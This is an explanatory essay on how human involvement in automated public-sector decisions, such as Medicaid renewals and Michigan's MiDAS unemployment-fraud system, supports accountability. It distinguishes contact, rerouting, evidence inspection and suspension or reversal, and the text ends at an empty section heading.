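# Forms of human involvement in automated government decisions, and what each contributes to accountability

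## How does an automated government decision run, and what does it mean to answer for one?

Public agencies make a very large number of binding decisions about individual people, such as who gets unemployment benefit, who may drive, and how much tax is due on a house. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) defines an administrative decision as one that settles, with legal force, what is lawful for a specific person or firm in a specific case. Computers have taken part in such decisions since the 1970s, when some tax offices began to calculate income tax with simple programmed rules, and they now do much more of the work. *Automated, Administrative Decision-making and Good Administration* (Røhl, 2022, the same researcher under the Danish spelling) reports an estimate by Sweden's National Audit Office that 13 national agencies made 137 million automated decisions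 in 2019, 121 million of them fully automated.

Public bodies often say that a human is involved in their automated decisions. That can mean an official whom a citizen can contact, or one who can send a case through a different process, examine the facts behind it, or stop the process and undo its results. What each of these officials can fairly answer for depends on how the decision was made and on what "answering for" it means.

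### A benefit renewal, step by step

An automated decision workflow is the chain of steps, some of them done by software, that takes a case from intake to a decision and its execution. Benefit renewals are a good example because they are frequent and mostly routine, and a mistake can stop somebody's money or medical care. In Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, federal rules require each state to try to renew a person's cover using data it can already get before asking the person for anything. *Ex Parte Explained*, a 2026 brief from the National Association of Medicaid Directors, describes how this works.

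The first step is intake. New claims come in on an application form, and for renewals the state's system selects each case 60 to 90 days before coverage ends.

In the next step, data matching, the software looks the person up in other databases and compares what it finds with the case file. For a working parent, the state often starts with its own wage records, which employers file every quarter. These can be several months old and often miss self-employment and gig work. Federal tax data may include self-employment but date from the last tax return. Commercial payroll data are the most current, but they cover only employers who contribute records, and states have to pay for them. KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* reports that fifteen states also enrol or renew people using income data already verified for food benefits. Any of these records can be wrong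 about the claimant's current circumstances even if it was accurate for the date it describes.

The system then applies a rule or a risk score. A rule is a fixed test, such as whether income falls below a limit. A risk score estimates how likely a case is to contain an error or fraud, usually from patterns in past cases. Somebody has to choose the score above which the system flags a case. Medicaid renewals rely on eligibility rules, and software, a caseworker or both may apply them.

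If the data confirm that the person qualifies, the agency renews the cover. If data are missing, or suggest that the person may no longer qualify, the agency must send out a renewal form and give the person at least 30 days to return it, according to Manatt's *CMS Issues Guidance on Six-Month Renewals in Medicaid*. Staff can then decide using the fuller file. After any decision, the agency sends a notice and carries the decision out, so cover continues or ends or, for a cash benefit, the payment goes out or stops. Anyone who disagrees can appeal, typically within the administration first and then to a court. Because the appeal comes last, the payment may already have stopped by the time anyone hears it.

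The default route in this chain, the path a case follows if no person acts, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Medicaid renewals are an example. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicaid, publishes the outcomes each month, and its *April 2026* snapshot counted 5.8 million people due for renewal. States renewed 47% of them from existing data and 22% from a returned form, and 12% were still waiting at the end of the month. The remaining 20% lost their cover (the percentages are rounded). States had found 5% ineligible on the basis of a form, while the other 15%, around 870,000 people, lost cover for procedural reasons, which usually means that a form or document never came back. About three in four people who lost cover therefore did so without anyone establishing that they were ineligible, although some of them would surely have failed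 the income test anyway, and the figures do not separate them out.

Although states follow the same federal requirement, the share renewed from existing data ranged from 5% in one state to 82% in another. From January 2027, adults who qualify under the programme's 2010s expansion will face renewal every six months instead of every twelve, so their cases will pass through the chain twice as often.

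### How much of it the software does

An agency can automate some of these steps but not others. StateScoop reports that Minnesota caseworkers were spending an estimated 70 minutes on each Medicaid renewal. The state partly automated case selection, automated the notices and made some other changes, and the time fell to 11 minutes. Caseworkers still worked on renewals but did a smaller part of the job.

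Most writing on the subject uses three categories: no automation, decision support and full automation. Røhl finds this too coarse and proposes six types, based on how decision authority is divided between the official and the software.

| Type | What the software does | What is left to the official |
|---|---|---|
| A. Minimal automation | Provides simple tools such as word processing | Nearly everything |
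| B. Acquisition and presentation of data | Collects and displays records | Choosing the steps and deciding |
| C. Suggested procedural steps | Also proposes what to do next | Deciding |
| D. Supported decisions | Also proposes a decision, or a short list | Accepting or rejecting the proposal |
| E. Automated decisions | Decides by fixed, explicit rules | Nothing before the decision |
| F. Autonomous decisions | Decides by learned patterns that may keep changing | Nothing before the decision |

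A Danish child protection system comes close to type C because it leads the social worker through the required steps but doesn't propose an outcome. A US system for disability benefits comes close to type D because it picks out likely "easy grants" for an official to review and approve. Few agencies fit a single type. In a Swedish study of driving licence permits that Røhl cites, officials handled 5% of cases manually and 41% with software support, and the other 54% involved no official.

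Røhl classifies a workflow by what people do in practice, whatever its designers intended. An agency may build a type D system, in which officials review every proposal. If their caseloads are so large that they approve whatever appears on the screen, the agency is running type E. Its organisation chart will still show a human decision, which makes it hard to work out later who decided what.

By design, the six types exclude software that carries out a decision unless a human steps in within a set time. Røhl found no example of this arrangement in the literature on administrative decisions. A newer scheme by Boos includes it as "offloading", and *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) uses that scheme in its review of 21 empirical studies. Leaving the arrangement out looks like a mistake. The Medicaid deadline works in much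 the same way, except that the claimant is the one who has to act.

*Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) gives the most detailed view of how automated decisions run inside government. It studied four Danish workflows through interviews, documents and days of watching caseworkers. In three of them (illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation), software made 70 to 80% of the decisions alone. When a case was complex or essential data were missing, the system proposed steps to an official, who carried them out and returned the case to the system. An official can therefore work on a case competently and in good faith without deciding it.

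### What accountability is

People use "accountability" loosely to praise well-run institutions. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complains that the word has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposes a narrow definition, in which accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or a whole agency, has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can be a superior, a court, an ombudsman, parliament or, in some arrangements, the affected citizen.

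The relation has three stages. The actor informs the forum about what happened and why. The forum then asks questions and can dispute the answers. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman often cannot punish anyone, but a critical report can lead parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information.

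Transparency and control can pass for accountability, but neither meets this test. An agency that publishes its eligibility rules and error rates is being transparent, which helps a forum a great deal, but nobody has yet had to justify anything. A manager who can give orders to a caseworker or switch off a system has control, but may never have to explain how they use it.

Accountability is also easily confused with legal liability, moral blame and job responsibility. Legal liability is exposure to a remedy or penalty under the law. It often falls on the agency as a whole, and a court can order compensation without identifying which official made the mistake. Moral blame is a judgement that a person did wrong. It needs no forum, since a colleague can blame an official without telling anyone. Job responsibility is the set of tasks that come with a post. An officer whose job is to clear a queue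 has that duty even if nobody ever asks about the work. Accountability begins when someone is entitled to question the officer, the officer has to answer, and the answer may have consequences.

### When it is fair to hold someone to account

Bovens's definition can be used to tell whether an accountability relation exists, but not whether it is fair to the person held to account, since a forum can summon and punish someone who had no way of preventing the harm. Fairness depends on whether the person knew or could have known what was going wrong, and whether they could have acted otherwise.

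Both come from the standard account of moral responsibility, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson applies to large organisations. As Thompson states it in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He does not accept ignorance as an excuse from people who chose not to know or neglected to find out. An executive need not have foreseen the particular error, in his view, if errors of that kind were probable. For example, a manager who runs eligibility checks on wage data several months old should expect some of the matches to be wrong.

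Thompson treats the excuse "I had no choice" similarly. Officials who say this usually mean that they disliked every option, and Thompson asks which alternatives were realistically available and judges the choice among those. The answer can be a matter of degree. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, because if it cleared one person, it would clear each of the others in turn, and no one would be responsible. An official who approves a stop that the software would have carried out anyway might be tempted to use a version of this excuse.

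The two conditions seem to matter more at some stages of accountability than at others. It is generally fair to ask a junior official with no power over a case to explain what a claimant said and what went into the file, but less fair to discipline that official for the outcome. Bovens similarly observes that schemes that hold one person to account for a whole organisation tend to meet moral objections at the judgement stage, when sanctions may be imposed.

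### The problem of many hands

In a large agency, one person rarely has both knowledge and power. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) named the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision, and in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

Automation involves more people in a decision, some of them in other agencies. In the Danish illness benefit workflow, the amount payable depends on salary data that arrive automatically from the tax authorities, with codes marking the type of pay. The tax authorities sometimes adjust those codes without clear warning. Salary data in the benefit system are then missing or faulty, and the system may issue a wrong decision that is formally the municipality's. Roehl and Crompvoets also found that managers were only partly aware of their formal responsibility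 for automated decisions and tended to assume the IT unit held it. The researchers could find no official document dividing up the oversight. One head of department, who described struggling to oversee such decisions, wondered whether managers had to do it at all.

Bovens lists four ways for a forum to decide who should answer. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, or hold the person at the top to account for everyone below. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which Bovens thinks suits only special cases such as small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each official by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last approach the most morally adequate, but it is also the most laborious, because the forum has to reconstruct what each person could see and do at the time.

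Some scholars doubt that the problem is as deep as its name suggests. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that conclusions about shortfalls of individual responsibility "in principle" are premature and rest largely on a faulty method. Thompson, too, now holds that forums could trace individual responsibility much further than they usually try to, but still thinks that all the individual faults together can look small beside the harm. The proposed remedy is to name people in advance whose task is to oversee the organisation's design and to change it, or recommend changes, when it produces errors. These people need independence and knowledge, which correspond to the two conditions above. It is hard to have both, because the people who know an organisation best are generally those closest to it.

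### An invented agency

A hypothetical agency handles 10,000 benefit renewals in a four-week month. A data match flags 1,000 of them as doubtful, and the other 9,000 are approved. Of the flags, 800 are right and 200 are wrong, meaning the claimant is still entitled to the money. The agency therefore gets 250 flags a week, 50 of them wrong. Payment stops 14 days after a flag unless an official acts.

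The agency could truthfully report either that its data match wrongly flags 2% of renewals or that one flag in five is a mistake. If officials leave the flags alone, then after the service's first two weeks about 500 flagged cases are inside the 14-day window at any time, 100 of them flagged in error. From then on, 50 people a week lose money they are entitled to.

Four people are involved in this process. A phone adviser takes calls from claimants, a triage officer sorts flagged cases, and a case examiner goes through the records in cases that reach that stage. The service's senior owner is in charge of the whole process, including the 14-day rule. None of them flagged anybody. The adviser may learn from a call on the second day that a flag is wrong but be unable to stop the 14-day countdown, while the senior owner, who could stop it for everyone, may never hear about the call.

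## What are the four forms of human involvement, and how do they differ from being "in the loop"?

The agency in the example could point to any of its four people and truthfully say that a human is involved in its renewals, which many agencies would call having a "human in the loop". The phrase roughly describes where a person is in the process, but a claimant would probably rather know what that person can find out and do. Four abilities matter here, and an official may have any one of them without the others. This is a working division, since none of the better-known schemes divides them in quite the same way.

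Contact means that an affected person can reach an official who can listen, explain and record, even if that official has no other powers. In the example, the phone adviser provides this. Rerouting power is the ability to move a single case to another path. The triage officer uses it to take a flagged renewal off the 14-day countdown and send it for manual review. Evidence inspection means having access to the underlying facts, records and reasons in a case, with the time and skill to check them. The case examiner does this work. The power to suspend or reverse is the authority to halt a process, for one case or for all, and to undo its effects. The senior owner holds this power.

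| Form | What the person can know | What the person can change | Reach | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | What the claimant says, and whatever is on the official's screen | The record of the case | One case | If a claimant rings before the payment stops, will someone who can see the case answer, and will the claimant's account be in the file afterwards? |
| Rerouting power | Enough to sort the case, such as the reason for the flag | The path the case follows | One case | If the official moves a case and nobody touches it again, will something different happen to it? |
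| Evidence inspection | The records behind the flag, their age and where they came from | Nothing directly, beyond adding a finding | Usually one case, though a sample can reveal a pattern | Could the official discover, in the time allowed, that this flag is wrong? |
| Power to suspend or reverse | Possibly nothing about any particular case | Whether the process runs and whether its effects stand | One case or the whole system | If the official ordered a halt today, would payments still stop tomorrow, and could people who have already lost money get it back? |

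All four questions concern what would happen in a real case, because official descriptions are a poor guide to that. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) gives an example from a public algorithm register, a government's published list of the software it uses. The register has an entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits, and describes the caseworkers as humans in the loop who have the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show their working conditions. Caseworkers might be short of time or have to justify any disagreement with Avola in a written report, which quality assurance staff then check.

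Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, also suspect that people who must file a report after each override will sometimes let a bad output stand. They distinguish such unattractive options from "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. A broken stop button is one example. Another would be a review queue that doesn't pause the 14-day countdown when a triage officer moves a case into it. The officer's screen would show a successful transfer, but the payment would still stop on the same day.

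### Why the forms are not rungs on a ladder

Suppose the claimant who rings on the second day explains that the wage record that triggered the flag comes from a job that ended months ago. The adviser can only write this down. The triage officer could move the case in seconds, but sorts flags by reason code, never speaks to claimants and has no reason to single this one out. The examiner could open the wage record and find the end date, but only if the case reaches them. If the agency has made the examiner's post advisory, the examiner can only write a finding and hope that somebody acts on it. The senior owner may never hear of the case.

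The senior owner has the most power of the four people but may well know the least about any particular claimant. Ranking the four by seniority would therefore be misleading, because the owner's role does not include the work of the other three.

Other writers also describe these forms of involvement occurring separately. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, mention the clerk at a motor vehicle office who can only answer complaints with "that's all the computer will let me do." The clerk provides contact but none of the other forms. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, imagine a paralegal who has to approve contract changes proposed by an AI system but may be unable to trace the reasons for them. They call this an accountability gap, because the paralegal has the authority to decide but too little evidence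 to decide on. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey of AI agents, lists the relevant evidence among a reviewer's needs, "together with" the authority to pause, reject or resume the work, which suggests that having one does not guarantee having the other.

One person can of course have several of the forms, and in a small office one person may have all four.

### Gates and switches

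*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what would happen without that person. A human in the loop is a "gate", because the process cannot produce a decision unless this person contributes. A human on the loop is a "switch", because the process produces decisions without this person by default, but they can prevent, change or override one. An official who must sign every refusal is a gate, even if the signing is routine, while an official who watches refusals go out and may stop one is a switch.

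By this definition, nobody in the example is in the loop when a payment stops, because it stops on day 14 even if none of the four people does anything. Crootof and colleagues use a looser definition, which covers anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm, including someone who merely rubber-stamps it. By that definition, the triage officer and the examiner are in the loop for the cases they handle. The same agency could therefore correctly answer either "yes" or "no" when asked whether it has a human in the loop.

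Baum and Laux divide switches into three modes:

- A synchronous switch can intervene before a decision takes effect. Elapsed time is irrelevant, so an official who cancels a stop on day 13 still counts.
- An asynchronous switch reviews past decisions, perhaps in a weekly audit, and changes how the process will treat later cases.
- An anticipatory switch sets limits in advance, such as the score above which the system flags a case, and can revise them after seeing how they work. If nobody can revisit the choice, Baum and Laux class it as design.

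Rerouting fits this scheme well. The triage officer is a synchronous switch, and moving a case to manual review makes whoever decides it a gate, because there is no decision until that person makes one. Suspension fits too, as long as it comes before the payment stops.

Reversal is harder to fit into this scheme. If a claimant's money stopped last month and an official now pays it back, the official has neither prevented the decision nor changed how the system will treat the next case. Contact has no causal place in the scheme, since the countdown continues whether or not anyone calls. The adviser's note matters only if it leads someone else to act.

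Inspecting evidence doesn't by itself change the chain of events either. Baum and Laux treat knowledge separately, under a stricter category called the human overseer. An overseer is a switch who is systematically prepared to monitor the process, and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging any is a gate but not an overseer.

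They also see a problem with giving both jobs to one person. Anyone whose contribution keeps the process moving is part of it and may lack the distance to judge it. If an agency must combine the jobs, they suggest adding an independent overseer at another level who looks at patterns across cases. This problem is a reason against the obvious remedy in the example, giving the examiner all four forms of involvement.

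### Levels of automation

The distinction between gates and switches divides human involvement differently from an older scheme. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) aimed to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. It applies a ten-level scale separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A benefits agency might therefore automate its data matching almost completely and its final decisions hardly at all.

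At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object and then goes ahead. At level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards, and at level 10 it acts on its own. Baum and Laux point out that the step from 5 to 6 looks like another small increase but turns a gate into a switch. If the responsible official is off sick for a fortnight, a level 5 system cannot stop anybody's payment, while a level 6 system stops every payment it proposed stopping. The 14-day rule puts the example at level 6, which Røhl's six types exclude.

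The scale works well for recording whether and when somebody can veto a decision, which covers suspension in a single case. It doesn't record whether that person can tell that a veto is needed, although the separate stages at least let us ask who gathered the information. It also describes only an operator working with a machine, so it leaves out a claimant on the phone and a second queue with different staff.

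Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, also agree with a colleague, Kaber, that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what happens. The levels are probably safer to use for describing how an agency has set up a workflow than for predicting what its officials will do.

### Nine reasons for including a human

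Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a lawmaker might want a human to play in the process. The roles can overlap, and they do not regard the list as exhaustive. The right-hand column below matches each role with the closest of the four forms.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Closest form |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for circumstances or counter bias | Evidence inspection, with power to reverse the result |
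| Resilience | Take over from a failing system, or stop it | Power to suspend |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Evidence inspection |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | Contact |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | None in particular |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | None |
| Friction | Slow the process down | None, since a required signature is enough |
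| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | None |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Contact |

These roles are purposes, whereas the four forms are abilities, and an agency can easily assign a purpose without the ability it requires. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, while a person who is there to justify decisions needs insight into them but no power to change them. They suggest that "mere powerless presence" may be enough for someone who is there to absorb the blame.

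Giving a human a corrective role also doesn't guarantee that errors will be corrected. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify fraud, and Crootof and colleagues cite an audit in which 93% of its fully automated accusations were wrong. Of the accusations a human had reviewed, 44% were still wrong.

Contact matches two of the nine roles, though it is neither a gate nor a switch. One is the dignitary role, which has two versions. In the strong version, a human's presence is itself a mark of respect. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, the human has to do something useful, such as taking account of individual circumstances or letting the person contest the decision. The phone adviser easily satisfies the strong version, but satisfying the weaker one depends on whether anybody acts on the adviser's notes.

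None of the nine roles quite matches rerouting. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, found this gap when studying consumer lending in Germany, partly through interviews with 19 experts. The banks' software gives each loan application a green, red or yellow light. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so a risk analyst reviews the application and decides largely independently of the software. Staff can also start a manual process when an applicant's circumstances do not fit the form, as one interviewee recalled doing for parents on parental leave. Züger and colleagues therefore propose a tenth role, "special case handling", and would widen the resilience role to include cases that the software passes to a human because it is uncertain.

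In the yellow-light procedure, however, the bank's management sets the rules that determine which cases go to an analyst, so an employee who merely forwards every yellow light has no rerouting power in the sense used here. Rerouting power belongs to the employee who spots an unusual applicant and starts the manual process.

### Knowledge, power and the state of the person

For Sterz and colleagues, the point of human oversight is to reduce risk, and an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

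- Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which actions are available and what they would do.
- Self-control is the ability to decide on any of those actions and follow through with it, which a person may lose through exhaustion or sheer boredom.
- Fitting intentions are intentions suited to the role, so that the person does want to reduce the risk.

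According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. Causal power and epistemic access closely resemble the power and knowledge that Thompson requires before blaming an official. Rerouting and the power to suspend or reverse are kinds of causal power, and evidence inspection is a kind of epistemic access. Contact can supply knowledge, but it is a minor source in this scheme, which concerns the overseer rather than the person the decision affects.

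The four forms do not cover an official's self-control or intentions. An examiner may have every record and plenty of time and still care mainly about clearing the queue. The forms describe what a post makes possible, so anyone judging a particular official's conduct would have to examine self-control and intentions separately.

Sterz and colleagues apply their conditions to one person at a time. In the example, the examiner has the knowledge and the senior owner has the power, so neither is an effective overseer, and the adviser and the triage officer aren't either. The agency's staff could meet all four conditions between them without any one person meeting them all. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the conditions, but they leave out group responsibility for simplicity, which is a considerable omission for government work, where divided tasks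 are normal.

People may also experience the forms as less separate than they are in a workflow. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight in which a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Feeling less knowledgeable is not the same as knowing less, but an examiner with no power over outcomes might gradually stop examining the evidence carefully.

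### Where the division is open to objection

Rerouting a case differs from an override, which is a human decision that departs from the system's output in a case. Züger and colleagues point out that sending a loan application to an analyst does not correct the software's output and instead "introduces a new decision path". A critic could call this a weak override, since moving a case off the automatic path arguably departs from the output already, but the person who reroutes a case need not have any view about how it should end. If the triage officer sends 100 flags chosen at random for manual review, about 80 of them will be right, and a competent reviewer will still stop those payments. A rerouted case can even turn out worse for the person concerned. One bank adviser described colleagues in the credit department who would turn a customer down because another firm in the same sector had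 once defaulted.

The critic's objection is stronger for single cases. While a renewal sits in the review queue, the claimant continues to be paid, as if somebody had suspended the stop to payments. A rerouted case is due for another decision, while a suspended one waits until somebody restarts it, but this difference disappears if the review queue never moves. It still seems worth distinguishing rerouting from suspension, because an agency can safely let a junior officer reroute cases one by one without also letting that officer halt the whole service.

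There is a stronger case for treating the power to suspend and the power to reverse as separate forms. If the example service has run for six weeks and nobody has acted on any flag, some 200 people have wrongly lost their payments, and 100 more wrongly flagged people are still inside the 14-day window. Suspending the software protects only the 100. To help the other 200, the agency has to identify them, reopen their cases and find the money, and an official with authority to stop the software may have no authority to do any of this. Sterz and colleagues likewise list intervening during operation and reversing faulty decisions as different kinds of influence.

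Halting and repaying are grouped together because both act directly on what happens to people, which the other three forms do not. On balance, a single form is workable if agencies answer the two halves of its test question separately, so that an agency that can halt but not repay has to say so.

The division into four forms also leaves things out, including the authority to decide what a claimant is entitled to. An official who must approve each refusal can hold up a case by not signing, but this is only a small power to suspend. A rerouted case needs someone with the authority to decide it.

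Inspecting the evidence in individual cases also doesn't show how well the system works as a whole. An examiner who finds one bad flag can't tell from it that one flag in five is bad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, but there may be nobody in the example who does this. Evidence inspection would have to include samples and error rates to fill this gap.

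The largest omission is the work of designing the system and setting its thresholds. Crootof and colleagues consider even their own definition of a human in the loop misleading, because focusing on the individual decision hides the people who chose the data, wrote the rules and bought the software. In their example of a lift, the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor, but not if it is only moving the car up and down. Baum and Laux's anticipatory mode covers the design choices that someone can still revise.

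The four forms concern what an official can do about a process that is already running, and the design of that process can matter more than all of them. *AllotNet* (2026) proposes a system for allocating humanitarian aid in which the software may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. A human can veto its results, set its parameters and ask why it ranked a household as it did. Under a similar rule in the example, payments would continue until an official confirmed a flag. If no official did any work, no one would wrongly lose a payment, but each week's flags would include 200 people who kept receiving money they were not entitled to. Under the 14-day rule, 50 entitled people a week would lose their income if no official did any work.

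## What does contact with an official contribute?

An adviser who can only talk and take notes can be useful, even though a phone call doesn't stop the 14-day countdown. The claimant and the agency often each know something the other doesn't, and a call is an easy way to share it.

The right to be heard is the formal version of this exchange. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how it works in Australia. An agency that expects to decide against somebody should ideally warn them and let them respond first. After deciding, it sends a notice that explains how to ask for a review. Anyone entitled to appeal can also request a statement of reasons, which should give the agency's findings of fact, the evidence for them and its reasoning. The right to be heard depends heavily on the notice and the reasons, because people cannot usefully answer a case they don't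 know.

Even an ordinary phone call with an official can contribute modestly to accountability. The claimant learns that a decision has been made and why, and can supply facts that the system lacks. Many people also value being listened to for its own sake. If the official writes the conversation down, an appeal body or ombudsman can later find out what the agency knew and when.

### What the adviser does after listening

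Some advisers can only read out what is on their screen. This helps a claimant whose notice never arrived, since they now know to appeal or to borrow money for the rent, but the agency learns nothing. Conticelli's *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* describes a hypothetical restaurant owner, modelled on a real Dutch case, who applies for a pandemic bonus through a government platform. The platform displays a message that she is ineligible and then blocks any correction. When she asks the responsible office about the message, she is told that it was the formal refusal. Nobody hears her side or gives her a reason, so she never finds out whether a clerical mistake cost her the money.

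Other advisers must log a dispute and pass it on. Such an adviser would note on the case that the claimant's job ended in March and send the note to somebody who can act, so the agency could no longer claim that it wasn't told.

An adviser may also have powers such as moving the case to manual review during the call. Claimants would presumably prefer this adviser to the other two. But if the payment then continues, it does so because the adviser could reroute the case; the adviser only learned from the conversation when to use that power. When an agency reports good results from its phone line, they may come from what it allows the staff to do rather than from the conversations.

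### MiDAS

In Michigan, people the state accused of unemployment fraud often could not reach anybody. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing the MiDAS system with private contractors in 2011 and put it into use in October 2013. The system cost $47 million, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Hello?* (2020). *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (Ranchordás, 2022) reports that it let the agency cut more than 400 workers, and that the number of fraud cases rose fivefold.

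MiDAS sent questionnaires to people it flagged for suspected fraud and processed the replies with "logic trees", fixed sequences of tests. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a later court case, explains that claimants received a fraud finding if they didn't return the questionnaire or if they picked certain multiple-choice answers. The agency sent notices to old addresses, or to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, and Ranchordás notes that it did not try other ways to reach them. Claimants had 30 days to contest a finding, and many saw the notice only after that. The state could then take money from their wages and tax refunds. Because the penalty was 400% of the alleged fraud, some demands reached $187,000.

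Many people phoned, but state auditors found that 89% of calls went unanswered during two separate week-long periods, according to Michigan Building Trades' *News Briefs*. Ranchordás also quotes a 2019 appeals court opinion, according to which the agency had answered or returned none of the last 50,000 calls to its help line before the audit. That is hard to reconcile with the audit, in which about one call in nine was answered, so 89% is the safer figure.

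Reaching an official did not necessarily help claimants either. Debra Singleton ran the unit that collected the alleged overpayments, and after MiDAS was introduced she mainly spoke with claimants by phone. When callers asked her unit about a fraud finding or an appeal, staff told them to hang up and call customer service because agency policy did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers, according to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. Singleton could not stop collection and testified that she knew nothing about the error rate.

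The 93% error rate that Crootof and colleagues cite for fully automated accusations comes from a state review that became public in December 2016, according to the Associated Press (2017). Ranchordás cites a study that found an error rate of 85% in 40,195 cases that MiDAS decided with no human involvement, or about 34,000 false accusations. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. This last figure is the least reliable guide to the overall error rate, since innocent people are probably more likely to appeal. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015.

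The agency's director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic fraud decisions switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. The agency told Michigan Public in a statement that trained staff were now investigating every fraud case and contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information (Cwiek, 2016). This restored the contact that MiDAS had removed. An April 2016 audit still found that the agency needed to explain better to people why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In January 2017 the state reassigned Moffet-Massey and admitted to "challenges" in how the agency had used MiDAS data, according to the State of Michigan's *Michigan UIA to improve customer service* (2017).

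Compensation took much longer. Claimants brought a class action, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people can, in most circumstances, sue the state for money when its officers violate their rights under the state constitution (ACLU of Michigan, *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*). That October, the state's attorney general announced a $20 million settlement. A separate federal case against individual officials failed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), the appeals court ruled for Moffet-Massey and another supervisor because the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures they faced violated clearly established law.

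With a working phone line, people could have learned of the accusation while they still had time to appeal, which would have helped many of them a great deal. The line would not have changed the logic trees, and talking to the collections unit did claimants little good. But thousands of callers would have been telling the agency's staff much the same story, and if anyone had been counting, the agency would probably have noticed the problem before nearly two years had passed.

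### Replacing staff with websites and chatbots

Michigan's phone problems outlasted MiDAS. Michigan Building Trades describes a follow-up audit of 311,186 calls made between August 2018 and June 2019. Only 21% went to the customer service queue, and 28% of the callers in that queue hung up. For the other 79% of calls, the agency had no data on whether the caller reached a self-service line, gave up or got no answer. An agency without this data can't really claim to offer contact, even if many of those callers were satisfied. In September 2019, the agency installed a new phone system with a chat function, and it said waiting times and abandoned calls fell dramatically afterward.

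People still wanted to talk to someone at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency in 2025. Its contact centre received 586,921 calls that year, nearly two for every claim the agency approved, according to *UIA 2025 annual report highlights progress toward a better unemployment insurance experience* (2026). The agency also held 119,719 appointments in person, by phone or online, while its website had 3.3 million unique visitors. These figures measure demand but don't show how many callers got what they needed.

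Ranchordás writes in *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* (2024) that government counters and human assistance are gradually disappearing as services go digital. In an opinion piece, *The automated gatekeepers of CT's safety net*, Scott (2026) argues that digital access "is not real access" for Connecticut families near financial crisis, because it assumes a working phone, internet, data, language access, digital literacy and time. The piece is better evidence of how access can fail than of how often it does. But the argument is plausible, because someone who has just lost an income may soon lose their phone contract too, and online-only services could then exclude them when they most need to dispute a decision.

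Estonia is the best counterexample. According to Ranchordás, its government services are fully digital, the law prohibits institutions from asking for information the state already holds, and parents of a newborn are offered benefits without applying. People have less need to call an agency that doesn't ask them for much. But Ranchordás also attributes this to a small population, good infrastructure and a favourable constitution, which larger countries can't easily copy. Michigan, by contrast, had automated the accusations in 2013 without making the service easier to use.

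A chatbot could arguably do part of an adviser's job. It can give the reason for a flag at any hour, and it could log a dispute. But it can't be held to account by a forum for misleading a caller or losing a message. If an agency replaces its advisers with a chatbot, another named person has to take on that accountability. Agencies may forget this because the chatbot appears to have replaced the whole post.

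### Is being heard worth anything if nothing changes?

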